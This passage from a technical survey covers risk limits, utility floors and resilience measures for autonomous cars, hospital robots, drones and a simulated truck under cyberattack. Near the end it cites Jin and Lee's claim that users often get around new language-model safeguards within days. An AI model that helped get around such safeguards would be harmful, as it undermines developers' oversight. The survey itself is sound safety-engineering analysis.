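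where $\lambda_s$ is how often the scenario occurs, $p_b$ is the probability that the car then behaves hazardously, $p_c$ is the probability that this causes a collision, and $p_i$ is the probability that the collision injures someone. Suppose (with invented numbers) that other cars cut in once every 10 hours, that one hazardous response in 10 causes a collision, and that one collision in 5 causes an injury. A budget of one injury per 100 million hours then allows a hazardous response to one cut-in in 200,000. The framework's own caveat is that such a calculation can be inaccurate when several of the probabilities depend on the same thing. Heavy rain, for instance, may make a hazardous response more likely and the collision harder to avoid.

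Developers of self-driving cars usually choose an injury budget by comparison with human drivers. In 2017 a German government ethics commission proposed licensing automated driving only if it promised less harm than human driving, a criterion now known as "positive risk balance". *Driving to Safety* (2016), by the US research organisation RAND, reports 32,719 deaths and 2.3 million reported injuries in nearly 3 trillion miles of American driving in 2013.

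The average over all human drivers is a poor baseline for any particular robotaxi. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, point out that the average includes drunk drivers, snow, and cars about 12 years old, while a new robotaxi may drive on empty city streets in good weather. In Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile varies about fivefold by road type alone. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, from the robotaxi company Waymo, add that public crash reports on automated vehicles lack the miles driven, which are needed to calculate a crash rate.

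The required safety margin over human drivers is also a matter of opinion. Koopman and Widen cite a survey-based estimate that people might tolerate cars four to five times as safe as human drivers, but would broadly accept only cars a hundred times as safe. They contrast this with the argument that a 10% improvement is reason enough to deploy.

### Why low limits are hard to verify

If harm occurs at a constant rate $\lambda$, the chance of seeing none in $N$ hours is $e^{-\lambda N}$. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below $\lambda$, testers need enough harm-free hours to make this chance at most 5%:

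$$e^{-\lambda N} \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad N \ge \frac{\ln 20}{\lambda} \approx \frac{3}{\lambda}.$$

Showing that a system meets a limit of one harm per million hours therefore takes about 3 million harm-free hours. That is 342 years of continuous operation for one robot, or about three and a half years for 100 robots. A single harm during the test raises the requirement to about 4.7 million hours. The aviation figure of $10^{-9}$ per hour requires 3 billion harm-free hours.

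The same calculation applies to miles. In March 2018, a contributor to the mailing-list thread *Autonomously Driven Car Kills Pedestrian* quoted RAND's result for the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Showing with 95% confidence that automated cars match this rate would take 275 million miles without a death, or 12.5 years for 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Injuries are about 70 times as frequent as deaths, so 4 million injury-free miles would support the corresponding claim about injuries. Koopman argues in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* that no company yet has enough data for a credible conclusion about deaths.

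In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli conclude that statistical testing cannot establish the reliability of life-critical software. Models that extrapolate from the errors found and fixed so far do not remove the need for excessive testing, and neither does running several separately written versions of a program.

The formula also assumes that nothing relevant changes during the test. A software update can invalidate the test hours logged before it. It also reaches the whole fleet at once, so one defect can cause many crashes together. Koopman and Widen mention power cuts and overloaded phone networks as other events that could affect hundreds of cars at the same time.

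Developers do have other evidence, however. A December 2025 contribution to the thread *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* argues that nobody builds such a vehicle without extensive precautions, so test driving should be judged by how much it adds to people's existing confidence. Suppose engineers are 90% sure that a robot's hazard rate is one per 10 million hours, and see a 10% chance that it is one per 100,000. After 300,000 hours without harm, that 10% should fall to about 0.6%. This takes only a tenth of the 3 million hours, but the conclusion depends on the engineers having had good reasons for their original 90%.

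### Estimating risk while the system runs

Test driving gives an average hazard rate, but the current rate may be many times higher after a camera fails or heavy rain sets in. A system can respond to the increase only if it has some estimate of the current rate. Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues at Vanderbilt University built such an estimator and described it in *ReSonAte* (2021).

The method starts from a bow-tie diagram, a standard picture in hazard analysis. Threats on the left lead to a "top event" in the middle, when control over the hazard is lost, and then to consequences on the right. Barriers on the connecting lines may interrupt the sequence. For the simulated car, the threats are a pedestrian crossing the road and a vehicle in the car's path. The barrier against both is the neural network that drives the car. If the network doesn't slow the car, the car approaches an obstruction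 at an unsafe speed, which is the top event. Automatic emergency braking is the remaining barrier before the consequence, a collision.

The calculation follows the diagram from left to right. Let $f_1$ and $f_2$ be the rates of the two threats, and let $b_1$, $b_2$ and $b_3$ be the probabilities that the barriers work in the current state $s$. This state consists of known faults, the weather and the outputs of monitoring programs. Then

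$$R_{\text{top}} = f_1(1-b_1) + f_2(1-b_2), \qquad R_{\text{collision}} = R_{\text{top}}\,(1-b_3).$$

Suppose the top event occurs 0.4 times a minute. In the simulations, emergency braking worked with probability 0.833 in dry weather or light rain, which gives 0.067 collisions a minute. In the heaviest rain, braking worked with probability 0.056, which gives 0.38 collisions a minute. With a failed radar, braking never worked, so every top event becomes a collision and the rate is 0.4 a minute. If collisions occur at rate $\lambda$, the chance of at least one within time $t$ is $1 - e^{-\lambda t}$. Over the next minute, that chance is 6% in dry weather or light rain, 31% in the heaviest rain and 33% with a failed radar.

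Hartsell and colleagues estimated the barrier probabilities by simulation. To study the neural network's response to vehicles, they ran 300 scenes in which a vehicle was the only threat, and varied the weather and camera faults. If the top event occurred in $k$ of the $n$ scenes with a particular fault, they estimated the barrier's success probability as $1 - (k+1)/(n+2)$. The added 1 and 2 keep the estimate from being exactly 0 or 1 when only a few scenes have that fault. They studied each condition separately and combined the results, which takes much less data than simulating every combination of blurred cameras, blocked cameras and unfamiliar images.

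The test covered 608 simulated runs with varied weather and faults, which averaged 0.829 collisions per minute. The changing estimates fitted the collision counts much better than a constant rate did, with a log-likelihood of −709.8 against −740.7, which means the observed counts were about 26 trillion times as probable under the changing estimates. The constant rate had an advantage in this comparison, because Hartsell and colleagues calculated it from the observed outcomes. On the other hand, they tested the method in the same simulator that had supplied its probabilities.

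When the predicted rate exceeded one collision per minute, the estimates were less accurate and tended to be too high. The risk calculation took only 0.3 milliseconds, but the monitoring programs that supplied its inputs lengthened each cycle of the car's software from 0.024 to 0.217 seconds.

In a smaller demonstration, an underwater robot was inspecting a pipeline when one thruster's efficiency dropped to 60%. The estimated likelihood of a collision rose to 0.25. After the robot redistributed the work among its thrusters, the estimate fell to 0.15, and the robot did not have to surface.

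The method assumes that barriers fail independently. A power fault that disabled both the neural network and the emergency brakes would break this assumption and make the estimate too low. The car also crashes almost once a minute, about 50 million times a limit of one collision per million hours, so it provides plenty of data. Hartsell and colleagues acknowledge that in mature products, random simulation would rarely produce the unusual combinations that cause accidents.

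They planned to add confidence bounds to the estimates. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, address a similar problem for a system that detects objects during automated parking. They combine a hazard analysis and fault trees in a Bayesian network. Fault trees show how component failures lead to a system failure, and a Bayesian network is a graph of variables and the probabilities that connect them. Current observations of the surroundings update the network, which then gives an expected level of performance and a variance. Two cars with the same expected performance may need different treatment if one estimate is much less certain.

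*CENTRY* (2026) extends continual risk estimation to AI systems in general. It criticises two recent schemes for controlling AI agents because neither breaks risk down into sources that people can diagnose and regulate separately. One of them permits an action only when the agent's capacity exceeds an estimated bound on unobserved risk by a safety margin. *State of the Art on Self-adaptive Systems* (2025) finds that systems that adjust themselves while running rarely take estimated risk into account.

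### Pressure towards the boundary

Setting a limit on risk and estimating the risk well do not keep a system far from the limit. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, explains why organisations tend to approach it. He pictures the possible ways of working as a region bounded by economic failure, unacceptable workload and unacceptable risk. The economic boundary resembles a utility floor, because a company that delivers too little for its costs cannot continue.

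Managers push work away from economic failure, and staff look for ways to save effort. People also vary their methods from day to day, which Rasmussen compares to the random motion of gas molecules. The two pressures push these variations towards the safety boundary. Each change may make sense on its own. Before the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized at Zeebrugge in 1987, different people had made decisions about passenger numbers, truck loads, schedules and crew working patterns, and none of them could easily see the combined effect.

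Backup protection can hide this drift. Suppose a dangerous event occurs once a year and each of three independent barriers stops it nine times out of ten. An accident then happens about once in 1,000 years. If staff bypass one barrier to save time, an accident happens about once in 100 years, but they could work that way for a whole career without noticing any difference.

Rasmussen doubts that wider safety margins are a lasting remedy, because people adapt and use up the extra room. Safety campaigns help only while they continue to counter the pressure for output. He prefers to make the boundary visible and let people practise coping near it. He argues that working close to a known boundary may be safer than relying on a wide margin that erodes unpredictably. His model has no units or measured distances. It also rests largely on investigations of disasters, which seldom include organisations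 that drifted towards the boundary and turned back.

Krasnovsky (2026), in *Toward Operationalizing Rasmussen in Evolving Software Systems*, tries to measure such drift in running software. Software can retry a failed request to another program. Retries often succeed, but they add work, and too many can overload a service. Krasnovsky set a limit of 50% on the share of attempts that were retries and recorded eight runs with deliberately introduced faults. In two runs the share was well below the limit, at 16.7%, but it had just fallen to that value in one and risen to it in the other. A check of the current value alone would miss this difference.

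Lowering the limit to 20% reduced the calculated distance to the boundary from 1.394 to 0.193, on a scale based on ratios between types of attempt, although the software's behaviour had not changed. A useful monitor should therefore record whether a change in distance came from the software's behaviour or from a new limit. Krasnovsky has not yet shown that crossing these limits leads to service failures, or that the measured direction predicts how the software's behaviour will change next.

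### One total or several limits

So far $R_{\max}$ has been a single number. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, and William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, argue that safety consists of meeting several separate limits. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), they call these "safety constraints" and include any limit that the people affected place on a system's risk or on other aspects of it. An acceptable system meets all of them. In symbols, a total adds up the probability $p_i$ of each harm times its severity $s_i$, while separate constraints limit several quantities $R_j$ individually:

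$$\sum_i p_i s_i \le R_{\max} \qquad \text{against} \qquad R_j \le c_j \ \text{ for every } j.$$

A total count of deaths leaves out who bears the risk and whether the car was breaking the law. Koopman illustrates this with a deliberately extreme example in which self-driving cars replace all human drivers in the United States and annual road deaths fall from about 40,000 to 10,000. However, everyone killed is a child on a school crossing, hit by a speeding car that has run a red light. Koopman expects that the public would reject these cars despite the lower total.

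A total can also hide a bad component. Koopman and Widen imagine a fleet with 10% fewer deaths than ordinary cars, where the entire improvement comes from automatic emergency braking. The computer driver is worse than a human driver would be in the same vehicle, but the automatic braking more than makes up for it. They call this a "risk subsidy".

One could give some harms more weight in the total, for example by counting a pedestrian's death twice. Koopman objects that any set of weights lets one group's safety concerns override another's. He prefers "satisficing", the economist Herbert Simon's term for setting thresholds and accepting an option that meets them all. Koopman's thresholds include being no worse than human drivers overall, driving defensively, obeying traffic rules unless there is a good reason not to, and not shifting risk onto any identifiable group of road users.

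There is also a good case for limiting total risk, because limits on individual hazards do not limit their sum. For example, a machine with 100 hazards, each causing harm once per 10 million hours, causes harm once per 100,000 hours. Koopman and Widen themselves note that ISO 26262, the main functional safety standard for road vehicles, does not explicitly require manufacturers to quantify the net risk of the whole vehicle. UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous vehicles, strongly recommends adding up the risks.

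A more basic argument is that every death matters, whichever group the victim belongs to. Rejecting the cars in Koopman's example would result in 30,000 more deaths a year. Koopman and Widen also describe a utilitarian position that would accept more deaths for a while if this brought much safer cars sooner. They consider this position ethically problematic. Separate limits also weigh lives against each other, because refusing any increase in pedestrian deaths, however many passengers would survive, gives the pedestrians' risk absolute priority. If no available design meets every limit, the limits alone do not show which design is least bad.

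Koopman wants robotaxis not to increase the harm from transport per head of population. In a related objection, a reader of Koopman's essay noted that robotaxis may let people make trips they could not make before. The reader would weigh the value of those trips against the added risk, as society already does when it allows motorway speeds above 40 miles per hour.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because Koopman keeps the total as one of his constraints. They disagree about a car that is safer than human drivers overall but fails one of his other constraints. Koopman concedes that meeting those other constraints might initially save somewhat fewer lives. Much of his argument is a prediction about what the public will accept, which does not settle whether the public would be right.

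Separate limits on rare harms are also harder to verify. If one group suffers 1% of road deaths, showing that its risk has not increased takes about 100 times as many miles as showing the same for everyone, or 27.5 billion instead of RAND's 275 million. Limits on behaviour take much less driving to verify, since an observer can count how often a car runs a red light without waiting for a collision.

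## The minimum useful level and recovery after disruption

The other half of the Dagstuhl condition, $U(t) \ge U_{\min}$, requires a utility scale on which to set the minimum. The seminar's formal-methods group, whose summary appears in the report by Burton and colleagues, discussed a robot that monitors and interacts with patients in the waiting room of a hospital emergency department. The group chose patients served per hour from the many qualities that could measure the robot's utility. It assumed an "acceptable threshold" on that scale but did not say who sets it or how.

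### Choosing the scale and the floor

A hospital can often derive a floor from what happens when the robot falls short. Suppose 20 patients are waiting and each needs a check every two hours, which makes 10 checks an hour. The robot normally does them all. If it slows down, the nurses can take over 6 an hour, so the robot must still do 4 or some checks will be missed. On a better-staffed shift, the floor might be zero. The manufacturer can't know how many patients or nurses there will be, which is a good reason for the hospital to set the floor.

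The seminar's group on law and ethics wanted stakeholders from several disciplines to help write requirements, and expected competing business and institutional interests. It also warned against requirements so conservative that they needlessly restrict the service. A manufacturer may prefer a minimum useful level that its product will always meet, while nurses who have to take over when the product falls short may want a higher one.

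The scale used to measure usefulness limits which calculations make sense. *An Experimentation Infrastructure for Quantitative Measurements of Cyber Resilience* (Ellis, Parker and colleagues, 2023) defines a system's functionality as the rate at which it accomplishes its mission. Adding up a rate over time gives an amount of finished work, so the area under a curve of checks per hour is a number of checks. Adding up a satisfaction score from 1 to 5 over an afternoon doesn't give a total with a similar meaning.

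Engineers often divide utility by its normal level, so that 100% means full service. This lets them compare a robot with a truck, but it can overrate a system whose normal level is low. A robot that drops from 10 checks an hour to 5 scores 50%, and one that drops from 6 to 5 scores 83%, though both do the same work during the fault. Such pairs are likely in practice, because preparing for disruption often reduces normal performance. For example, the seminar's group on nature-inspired methods noted that tightly synchronised railway timetables carry more traffic than looser ones but tolerate fewer delays.

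The normal level may also change from minute to minute. A truck's fuel efficiency drops on every climb, so a fixed minimum would trigger an alarm each time. Ellis and colleagues therefore compare an attacked truck with an undisturbed one at the same point in its journey.

### Scoring partial failure

In engineering, reliability usually means the probability that a system completes its mission without failing. This definition suits a light bulb better than a computer that loses one processor and keeps running more slowly. In 1980 the computer scientist John Meyer proposed a measure for such machines called performability. It gives a probability for each level of performance the system might achieve over a period, rather than a single probability of success.

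Suppose two robots share a larger waiting room. Each can do 10 checks an hour, and each is out of order on one shift in ten, independently of the other. Both work on 81% of shifts, only one works on 18%, and neither works on 1%. Together they average 18 checks an hour. They miss a floor of 10 checks an hour on 1% of shifts, and a floor of 12 on 19%.

These probabilities don't show how service falls and returns during a single bad shift. For that, engineers commonly draw a resilience curve, which the earthquake engineer Michel Bruneau and colleagues introduced in 2003 for communities hit by earthquakes. The curve $Q(t)$ shows the quality of a community's infrastructure as a percentage of normal. It drops when the earthquake strikes and climbs back as repairs proceed. The loss is the area between the curve and 100%:

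$$\text{loss} = \int_{t_0}^{t_1} \bigl(100 - Q(t)\bigr)\,dt.$$

If service drops by 60 points and recovers in a straight line over 10 days, the loss forms a triangle with an area of 300 percentage-point days, equal to three days without any service. A 20-point drop that takes 30 days to repair has the same area, but only the 60-point drop violates a floor of 50%.

The Dagstuhl formal-methods group wanted measures that would also capture such worst cases. It took settling time and overshoot from control theory, which studies how systems return to a target after a disturbance, and added several measures relative to the floor. To see how these measures differ, suppose the waiting-room robot normally does 10 checks an hour and its floor is 4. It develops a fault at 9:00 and does 2 checks an hour until 10:00, then 6 an hour until 10:30. It catches up at 12 an hour until 11:00, then returns to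 10.

| Measure | What it records | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Settling time | Time until utility is back near normal and stays there | 2 hours |
| Overshoot | How far utility rises above normal on the way | 20% |
| Time under threshold | Time spent below the floor | 1 hour |
| Percentage under threshold | How far utility falls below the floor | 50% |
| Area under threshold | Shortfall below the floor, added up over time | 2 checks |

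The area under the threshold is the number of checks that nobody did in this case. Compared with the robot's normal rate, the net loss is 9 checks, but most of that is extra work for the nurses. Overshoot is harder to interpret because it is an error in a heating system but clears a backlog in a waiting room. A robot that hurries to catch up may also be riskier.

The group also listed a "percentage of settling", which presumably records how much of its normal level the system regains. This measure matters when a system never fully recovers. In *Developing a Quantitative Resiliency Approach*, Paglioni, Troxell and colleagues (2026) trace two ideas of resilience that treat this case differently. In the classical engineering idea, a system has one resting state, and resilience is how quickly the system returns to it. In the ecological idea, which goes back to C. S. Holling's work in 1973, a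 system can have several resting states, and resilience is how big a shock it can absorb before it moves to another one.

A robot that permanently slows from 10 checks an hour to 8 never recovers in the first sense, but in the second sense it has moved to a new resting state well above the minimum useful level. Paglioni and colleagues find no unified way to measure the return to performance. They also observe that a system has to fail before anyone can see how it responds, so engineers have little evidence about how a very reliable robot recovers.

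### Adding up risk after a shock

Total exposure plays the same role for risk as lost service does for utility. The total of $r_0/\lambda$ that Vogel and Langendörfer give depends on the assumption that risk has a stable resting point at zero. Close to that point, the rate of change is roughly proportional to the risk that remains,

$$\frac{dr}{dt} = -\lambda r,$$

where $\lambda$ is the damping rate. Risk then falls by the same fraction in every hour, which gives their exponential curve, and the total is

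$$\int_0^\infty r_0 e^{-\lambda t}\,dt = \left[-\frac{r_0}{\lambda}e^{-\lambda t}\right]_0^\infty = \frac{r_0}{\lambda}.$$

Halving the peak therefore lowers the total as much as doubling the damping rate does. Vogel and Langendörfer associate the peak mainly with how well a system anticipates trouble, and the damping rate with how well it adapts afterwards. Their $r$ is a normalised score, so the total can rank systems but is not a probability of harm. If $r$ were a hazard rate, a small total would be close to that probability.

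Their battery-powered example does not satisfy the assumption that risk converges to zero. The system is under continuous load and recharges from the sun, and its risk rises as stored energy falls. They say that its risk may settle at a level above zero, set by the balance of supply and consumption. Total risk over all future time would then be infinite, with or without a shock, because even a resting level of 0.1 adds 2.4 score-hours every day.

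The formula can be repaired by counting only the excess over the resting level $r_\infty$:

$$\int_0^\infty \bigl(r(t) - r_\infty\bigr)\,dt = \frac{r_0 - r_\infty}{\lambda}.$$

With a peak of 0.5, a resting level of 0.1 and a damping rate of 0.5 per hour, the shock adds 0.8 to the total risk. The original formula gives 1.0, which is neither the total risk nor the part due to the shock. The resting level also changes as sunshine varies through the day, so a fairer comparison would subtract the risk of an identical system that had no shock.

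Exponential decay is also a doubtful description of the first few hours. It holds for small departures from the resting point, but people worry most about large ones. In the paper's "reactive" configuration, the system switches off non-critical parts only after it has lost a lot of energy. If excess risk stays at its peak for a time $T$ before it starts to decay, the total excess risk is the peak times $(T + 1/\lambda)$. A one-hour delay would raise the 0.8 above to 1.2. Vogel and Langendörfer present the example as an illustration and say that it doesn't validate the model empirically.

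Even with the correction, a system that breaks both limits can have better totals than one that breaks neither. Suppose two systems face the same disruption, with the safety boundary set at 0.3 above the resting level and the utility floor at 50% of normal service.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Peak excess risk | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Damping rate | 0.5 per hour | 0.1 per hour |
| Utility after the shock | Zero for 1 hour | 60% for 5 hours |
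| Cumulative excess risk | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Lost service | 1 hour | 2 hours |
| Time above the safety boundary | About 35 minutes | None |
| Time below the utility floor | 1 hour | None |

System A has less cumulative risk and loses less service than System B, but only System B stays within both limits throughout. System A exceeds the safety boundary until $0.4e^{-0.5t}$ falls to 0.3, which takes $\ln(4/3)/0.5 \approx 0.58$ hours, and it spends an hour below the minimum useful level.

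Stricter limits reverse the result, and System A copes better. With a boundary of 0.05 and a floor of 70%, System A spends 4.2 hours above the boundary and one hour below the floor, while System B spends 6.9 hours above the boundary and five hours below the floor. Which system copes better therefore depends on the limits chosen.

### Recovery as a requirement

The measures above describe a recovery after it has happened, whereas Chen, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *An STL-based Formulation of Resilience in Cyber-Physical Systems*, specify in advance what recovery is acceptable. They use signal temporal logic, a form of temporal logic for measured quantities that attaches time limits to "always" and "eventually". Their first example is a self-driving car that should stay in its lane. Another vehicle may occasionally force it out, so requiring it never to leave is too strict, but if it only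 had to return eventually, it could leave again immediately.

For any requirement $\varphi$, Chen and colleagues ask for two things. Recoverability means that $\varphi$ becomes true again within a time $\alpha$. Durability means that it then stays true for at least a time $\beta$. In symbols,

$$R_{\alpha,\beta}(\varphi) = \neg\varphi \;\mathbf{U}_{[0,\alpha]}\; \Box_{[0,\beta)}\,\varphi,$$

where $\mathbf{U}$ stands for "until". The formula says that $\varphi$ is false until some moment no later than $\alpha$, and true for a period of length $\beta$ from then on. With both limits finite, this is a safety property for the same reason as "back within $T$ minutes".

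The score is a pair of numbers. The first is how much earlier than the deadline $\alpha$ the robot recovers, and the second is how much longer than the required time $\beta$ it then stays recovered. Let $\varphi$ be "utility is at or above the floor", $\alpha$ be 10 minutes and $\beta$ be 30 minutes. A robot whose utility returns to the floor after 6 minutes and then stays at or above it for 50 minutes scores $(4, 20)$. A negative number means the robot missed that limit.

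Only the first recovery counts, so a robot that recovers after 3 minutes, fails a minute later and recovers for good after 8 minutes scores $(7, -29)$. This robot would satisfy a looser formula, "a good half-hour begins at some point in the next 10 minutes". Chen and colleagues reject that formula because several recoveries might match it and it doesn't determine which one to score. To assess later recoveries too, one can require $R_{\alpha,\beta}(\varphi)$ at every moment and look at the worst scores.

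Pairs can't always be ranked, so there are sometimes several worst or best scores. For example, $(3,3)$ has better recovery and $(2,5)$ has better durability, so the method keeps both. It ranks $(1,1)$ above $(-2,3)$ because $(1,1)$ meets both limits and $(-2,3)$ misses one.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on a simulated drone that delivers packages to two rooftops during a 130-second flight. They set both limits to 4 seconds. The second delivery required the drone to begin a three-second hover at the drop-off point within 65 seconds. This requirement scored $(-0.2, 65.05)$. It was false at take-off and became true after 4.2 seconds, so the hover began about 69 seconds into the flight.

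The load made the drone spiral as it climbed, and it repeatedly came within 1.5 metres of a building, closer than its rules allowed. If $\varphi$ is "keeps its distance for the rest of the flight", the score is $(-73.3, 48.7)$, because $\varphi$ only became true 77.3 seconds in. When Chen and colleagues scored each breach separately, the worst score was $(-0.25, 5.8)$, because the drone took 4.25 seconds to get clear and then stayed clear for 9.8 seconds. The same flight therefore misses its recovery limit by 73.3 seconds or by 0.25 seconds, depending on where "always" appears in the formula.

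The end of a recording causes another difficulty. The drone never broke its height limit of 120 metres, yet its moment-by-moment score for height is $(4, -4)$ because no time remained at the last instant of the flight to show durability. A hospital that scored its robots at the end of each shift would need a rule for recoveries still under way when the shift ended.

The other test simulated a flock of 30 agents for 500 seconds. During three 50-second periods, random displacements moved 20 of the agents by up to 20 metres. With both limits set to 30 seconds, one of the worst scores for keeping the flock connected was $(-42.7, 17.2)$, meaning the flock took 72.7 seconds to reconnect and then stayed connected for 47.2 seconds. Chen and colleagues based these limits on the time a flock needs to form. They had chosen the drone's 4-second limit to make repeated violations visible, not to reflect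 a delivery company's needs.

Saoud, Jagtap and Soudjani (2024), in *Temporal Logic Resilience for Dynamical Systems*, ask a different question, namely how large a disturbance a system can take without breaking its requirement at all. This is closer to the ecological idea of resilience. For a starting state $x$ and a requirement $\psi$ that the undisturbed system satisfies, they define resilience as

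$$g_\psi(x) = \sup\{\varepsilon \ge 0 : \text{every run from } x \text{ with disturbances up to } \varepsilon \text{ satisfies } \psi\}.$$

Suppose a robot's steering halves its distance from the middle of a corridor every second, but each second somebody may also shove it sideways by up to $\varepsilon$ metres. If every shove goes the same way, the distance approaches $\varepsilon + \varepsilon/2 + \varepsilon/4 + \ldots = 2\varepsilon$. A robot that has to stay within 1 metre of the middle indefinitely can therefore tolerate shoves of up to half a metre.

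Saoud and colleagues prove that the resilience for two requirements together is the smaller of the two separate values. If the robot stays safe under shoves of up to 0.5 metres but delivers on time only under shoves of up to 0.3 metres, its resilience for both is 0.3 metres. They compute the value exactly for some requirements on linear systems and give lower bounds for nonlinear systems. The value does not describe what happens after a larger shove, when recovery time starts to matter.

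A system may also face several disruptions in one mission. Ban Kirigin, Comer and colleagues (2024), in *Technical Report*, call a system resilient if it can reach its goal by a deadline despite a set number of disruptions that an adversary chooses. Their example is a researcher who must get from Frankfurt to Dubrovnik in time for a conference's main event, even though flights and the programme may change.

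With no disruptions, a checker needs to find one plan that works. With one disruption, it needs to find a plan that can be revised to work after any possible disruption. Each further disruption adds another condition of the form "for every disruption, there is a revised plan". Ban Kirigin and colleagues prove that, for the class of systems they study, the problem with $n$ disruptions is as hard as any in level $2n+1$ of the polynomial hierarchy, a sequence of problem classes that most computer scientists believe get strictly harder. They also checked the travel example automatically, so the result does not rule out checking small cases.

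### A truck under cyberattack

The US Army Research Laboratory wanted to know whether adding a defence to a vehicle makes it more resilient. A table-top exercise had produced too little data, and real vehicles were too expensive for the number of runs required. Ellis and colleagues therefore connected real electronic control units, from a Toyota security test bed, to a six-wheel-drive truck simulated in a video-game engine. The course was about 151 km long and included flat road, off-road stretches, hills, a long climb and a long descent.

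In their case study, the attack stopped the truck's fan controller from switching off the engine's cooling fan. The fan takes about 50 horsepower, which cuts the torque available to the wheels by roughly a quarter. Defence software watched the coolant temperature, waited to rule out a passing anomaly, and then reinstalled the controller's software, which put the controller out of action for 20 seconds. (The controller was itself simulated, and the experiment imitated the effects of malware without using any.)

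Each run lasted 800 seconds. An attack at 283 seconds reduced the area under the fuel-efficiency curve by 10.76% over the interval in which the attacked truck differed from the undisturbed one. An attack at 619 seconds reduced it by 11.42%.

Ellis and colleagues also fitted an equation for functionality $F$, where 1 is normal:

$$\frac{dF}{dt} = (1 - F)\,B(t) - F\,M(t).$$

$M$ is the malware's strength while it does damage, and $B$ is the strength of the recovery once it begins. In the first run, $M$ was 0.008 from second 307 to second 408, and $B$ was 0.048 after that. While the malware acts, functionality decays exponentially. Once recovery begins, the shortfall decays exponentially at rate $B$, as excess risk does in Vogel and Langendörfer's model.

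Solving the equation with these values gives a low point of $e^{-0.008 \times 101}$, or about 45% of normal, with about 15 seconds spent below 50%. The 10.76% loss in area makes the disruption seem milder than this. In the fit, recovery worked at six times the rate of the damage but began about 100 seconds later, so faster detection would probably save more service than faster repair. However, a shorter wait would also make the defence more likely to reset a healthy controller.

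Two attacks on one route are too few to tell how far the result depends on the truck or the terrain, but experimenters can use the test bed to vary the terrain, the target speed, the timing of the attack and the pairing of attack and defence. *Quantitative Measurement of Cyber Resilience* (2023) likewise describes a method for repeatable, systematic experiments in which a truck with an autonomous cyber-defence system drives its route.

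For missions with several objectives, Ellis and colleagues combine the separate scores by taking their root mean square. This penalizes uneven performance less than an ordinary average does. If a truck keeps one of two equally important objectives at 100% and loses the other completely, the combined score is $\sqrt{(1^2 + 0^2)/2}$, or 71%, whereas an ordinary average would be 50%. Setting a separate minimum for each objective would reveal the loss immediately.

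*A Mission-Centric Cyber-Resilience Benchmark for Silent-Watch Operation of Electrified Ground-Platform Power Architectures* (2026) simulates attacks on a military vehicle's electrical power system and separately reports endurance, service to critical equipment, exposure to unsafe voltage and the delay in detecting the attack. Exposure to unsafe voltage measures safety and service to critical equipment measures utility, so a reader can apply a limit to each. The benchmark's two software versions give identical results, which confirms that the developers translated the model correctly but not that it resembles a real vehicle. The Army's case study has no safety measure to accompany its fuel-efficiency score, which would not show whether the loss of torque had endangered the truck or anybody near it.

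### Getting better with each disruption

An antifragile system should handle its tenth disruption better than its first. To measure this, the Dagstuhl formal-methods group discussed summing settling times and percentages over all the disruptions in one period to get a resilience figure, then comparing it with the next period's figure. If $\rho_k$ is the resilience in period $k$, antifragility is the change $\rho_{k+1} - \rho_k$, which the group informally described as the first derivative of resilience.

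A system's rate of improvement doesn't show how well it performs. A hospital would prefer a robot that always recovers in 10 minutes to one that cuts its average recovery time from 10 hours to 8, but only the second is antifragile. A seminar group that included Vincenzo Grassi, of the University of Rome "Tor Vergata", similarly noted that antifragility implies that a system can improve its resilience, but not that the system is resilient. The improvement must also stop eventually, because recovery time can't fall below zero.

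Grassi and his colleagues Raffaela Mirandola and Diego Perez-Palacin use the established vocabulary of dependable computing to describe antifragility as a way of attaining resilience. Another seminar group built on their account by dividing a system's possible states into those it can survive and those that amount to catastrophic failure. Like an ordinary adaptive system, an antifragile system chooses a response to an event, but it also changes how it chooses, which moves the boundary between survivable and catastrophic states. Grassi and Perez-Palacin suggest using a digital twin, a simulated copy of the running system, to build such systems.

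When disruptions are few, a real improvement in recovery time is hard to distinguish from chance. Suppose a robot has 12 faults a month, its recovery times have a standard deviation of 10 minutes, and the average falls from 20 minutes to 15 from one month to the next. The standard error of that difference is about 4 minutes, so chance could easily explain it. The difference would reach two standard errors only with about 32 faults in each period. The formal-methods group therefore asked for periods long enough to contain a statistically relevant set of disruptions.

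The second month may also have had milder faults. One of the seminar's smaller groups proposed accounting for the severity of events, if someone can measure it separately from the damage done. The participants also disagreed on how steady the improvement has to be. The safety group allowed setbacks, but a group using control theory defined antifragility as a monotonic increase in resilience, so a system whose resilience fell in even one month would not qualify.

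Jin and Lee (2025), in *Position*, apply the idea to AI safety. They argue that a test passed once, before release, soon loses its value because conditions change and attackers adapt. As evidence they cite language models, for which users often find ways around new safeguards within days. Their measure starts from the gap between the best possible strategy in the real world and the one that looks best under developers' current understanding of it. In simplified form,

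$$\Delta(t) = V(\pi^*) - V(\pi_t), \qquad \mathcal{R}(T) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Delta(t),$$

where $V$ is the real-world value of a strategy, $\pi^*$ is the best one and $\pi_t$ is the one in use at time $t$. Jin and Lee call a system antifragile if $\mathcal{R}(T)$ falls as time goes on, and fragile if it rises.

Because $\mathcal{R}(T)$ is a running average, it can fall while the system is getting worse. If the gaps in four successive periods are 10, 2, 3 and 4, the averages are 10, 6, 5 and 4.75. This system counts as antifragile under the definition, although its gap has doubled since the second period. Comparing successive periods, as the Dagstuhl group proposed, would show the decline.

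The two definitions also differ on who does the learning. Toyota's Potaro robots fail the seminar's definition because engineers made the improvement, but they could qualify under Jin and Lee's, which counts improvements in the understanding of a whole community of developers.

Jin and Lee also argue that rare catastrophic surprises are inevitable in complex systems. They rely on a theorem that, in any environment with at least three states and two steps, some mistaken picture of the world makes a disastrous strategy look best. The theorem shows only that such mistakes are possible. To argue that real developers will always make some of them, Jin and Lee draw on history, including attacks on machine-learning systems that researchers had thought impractical until somebody demonstrated them.

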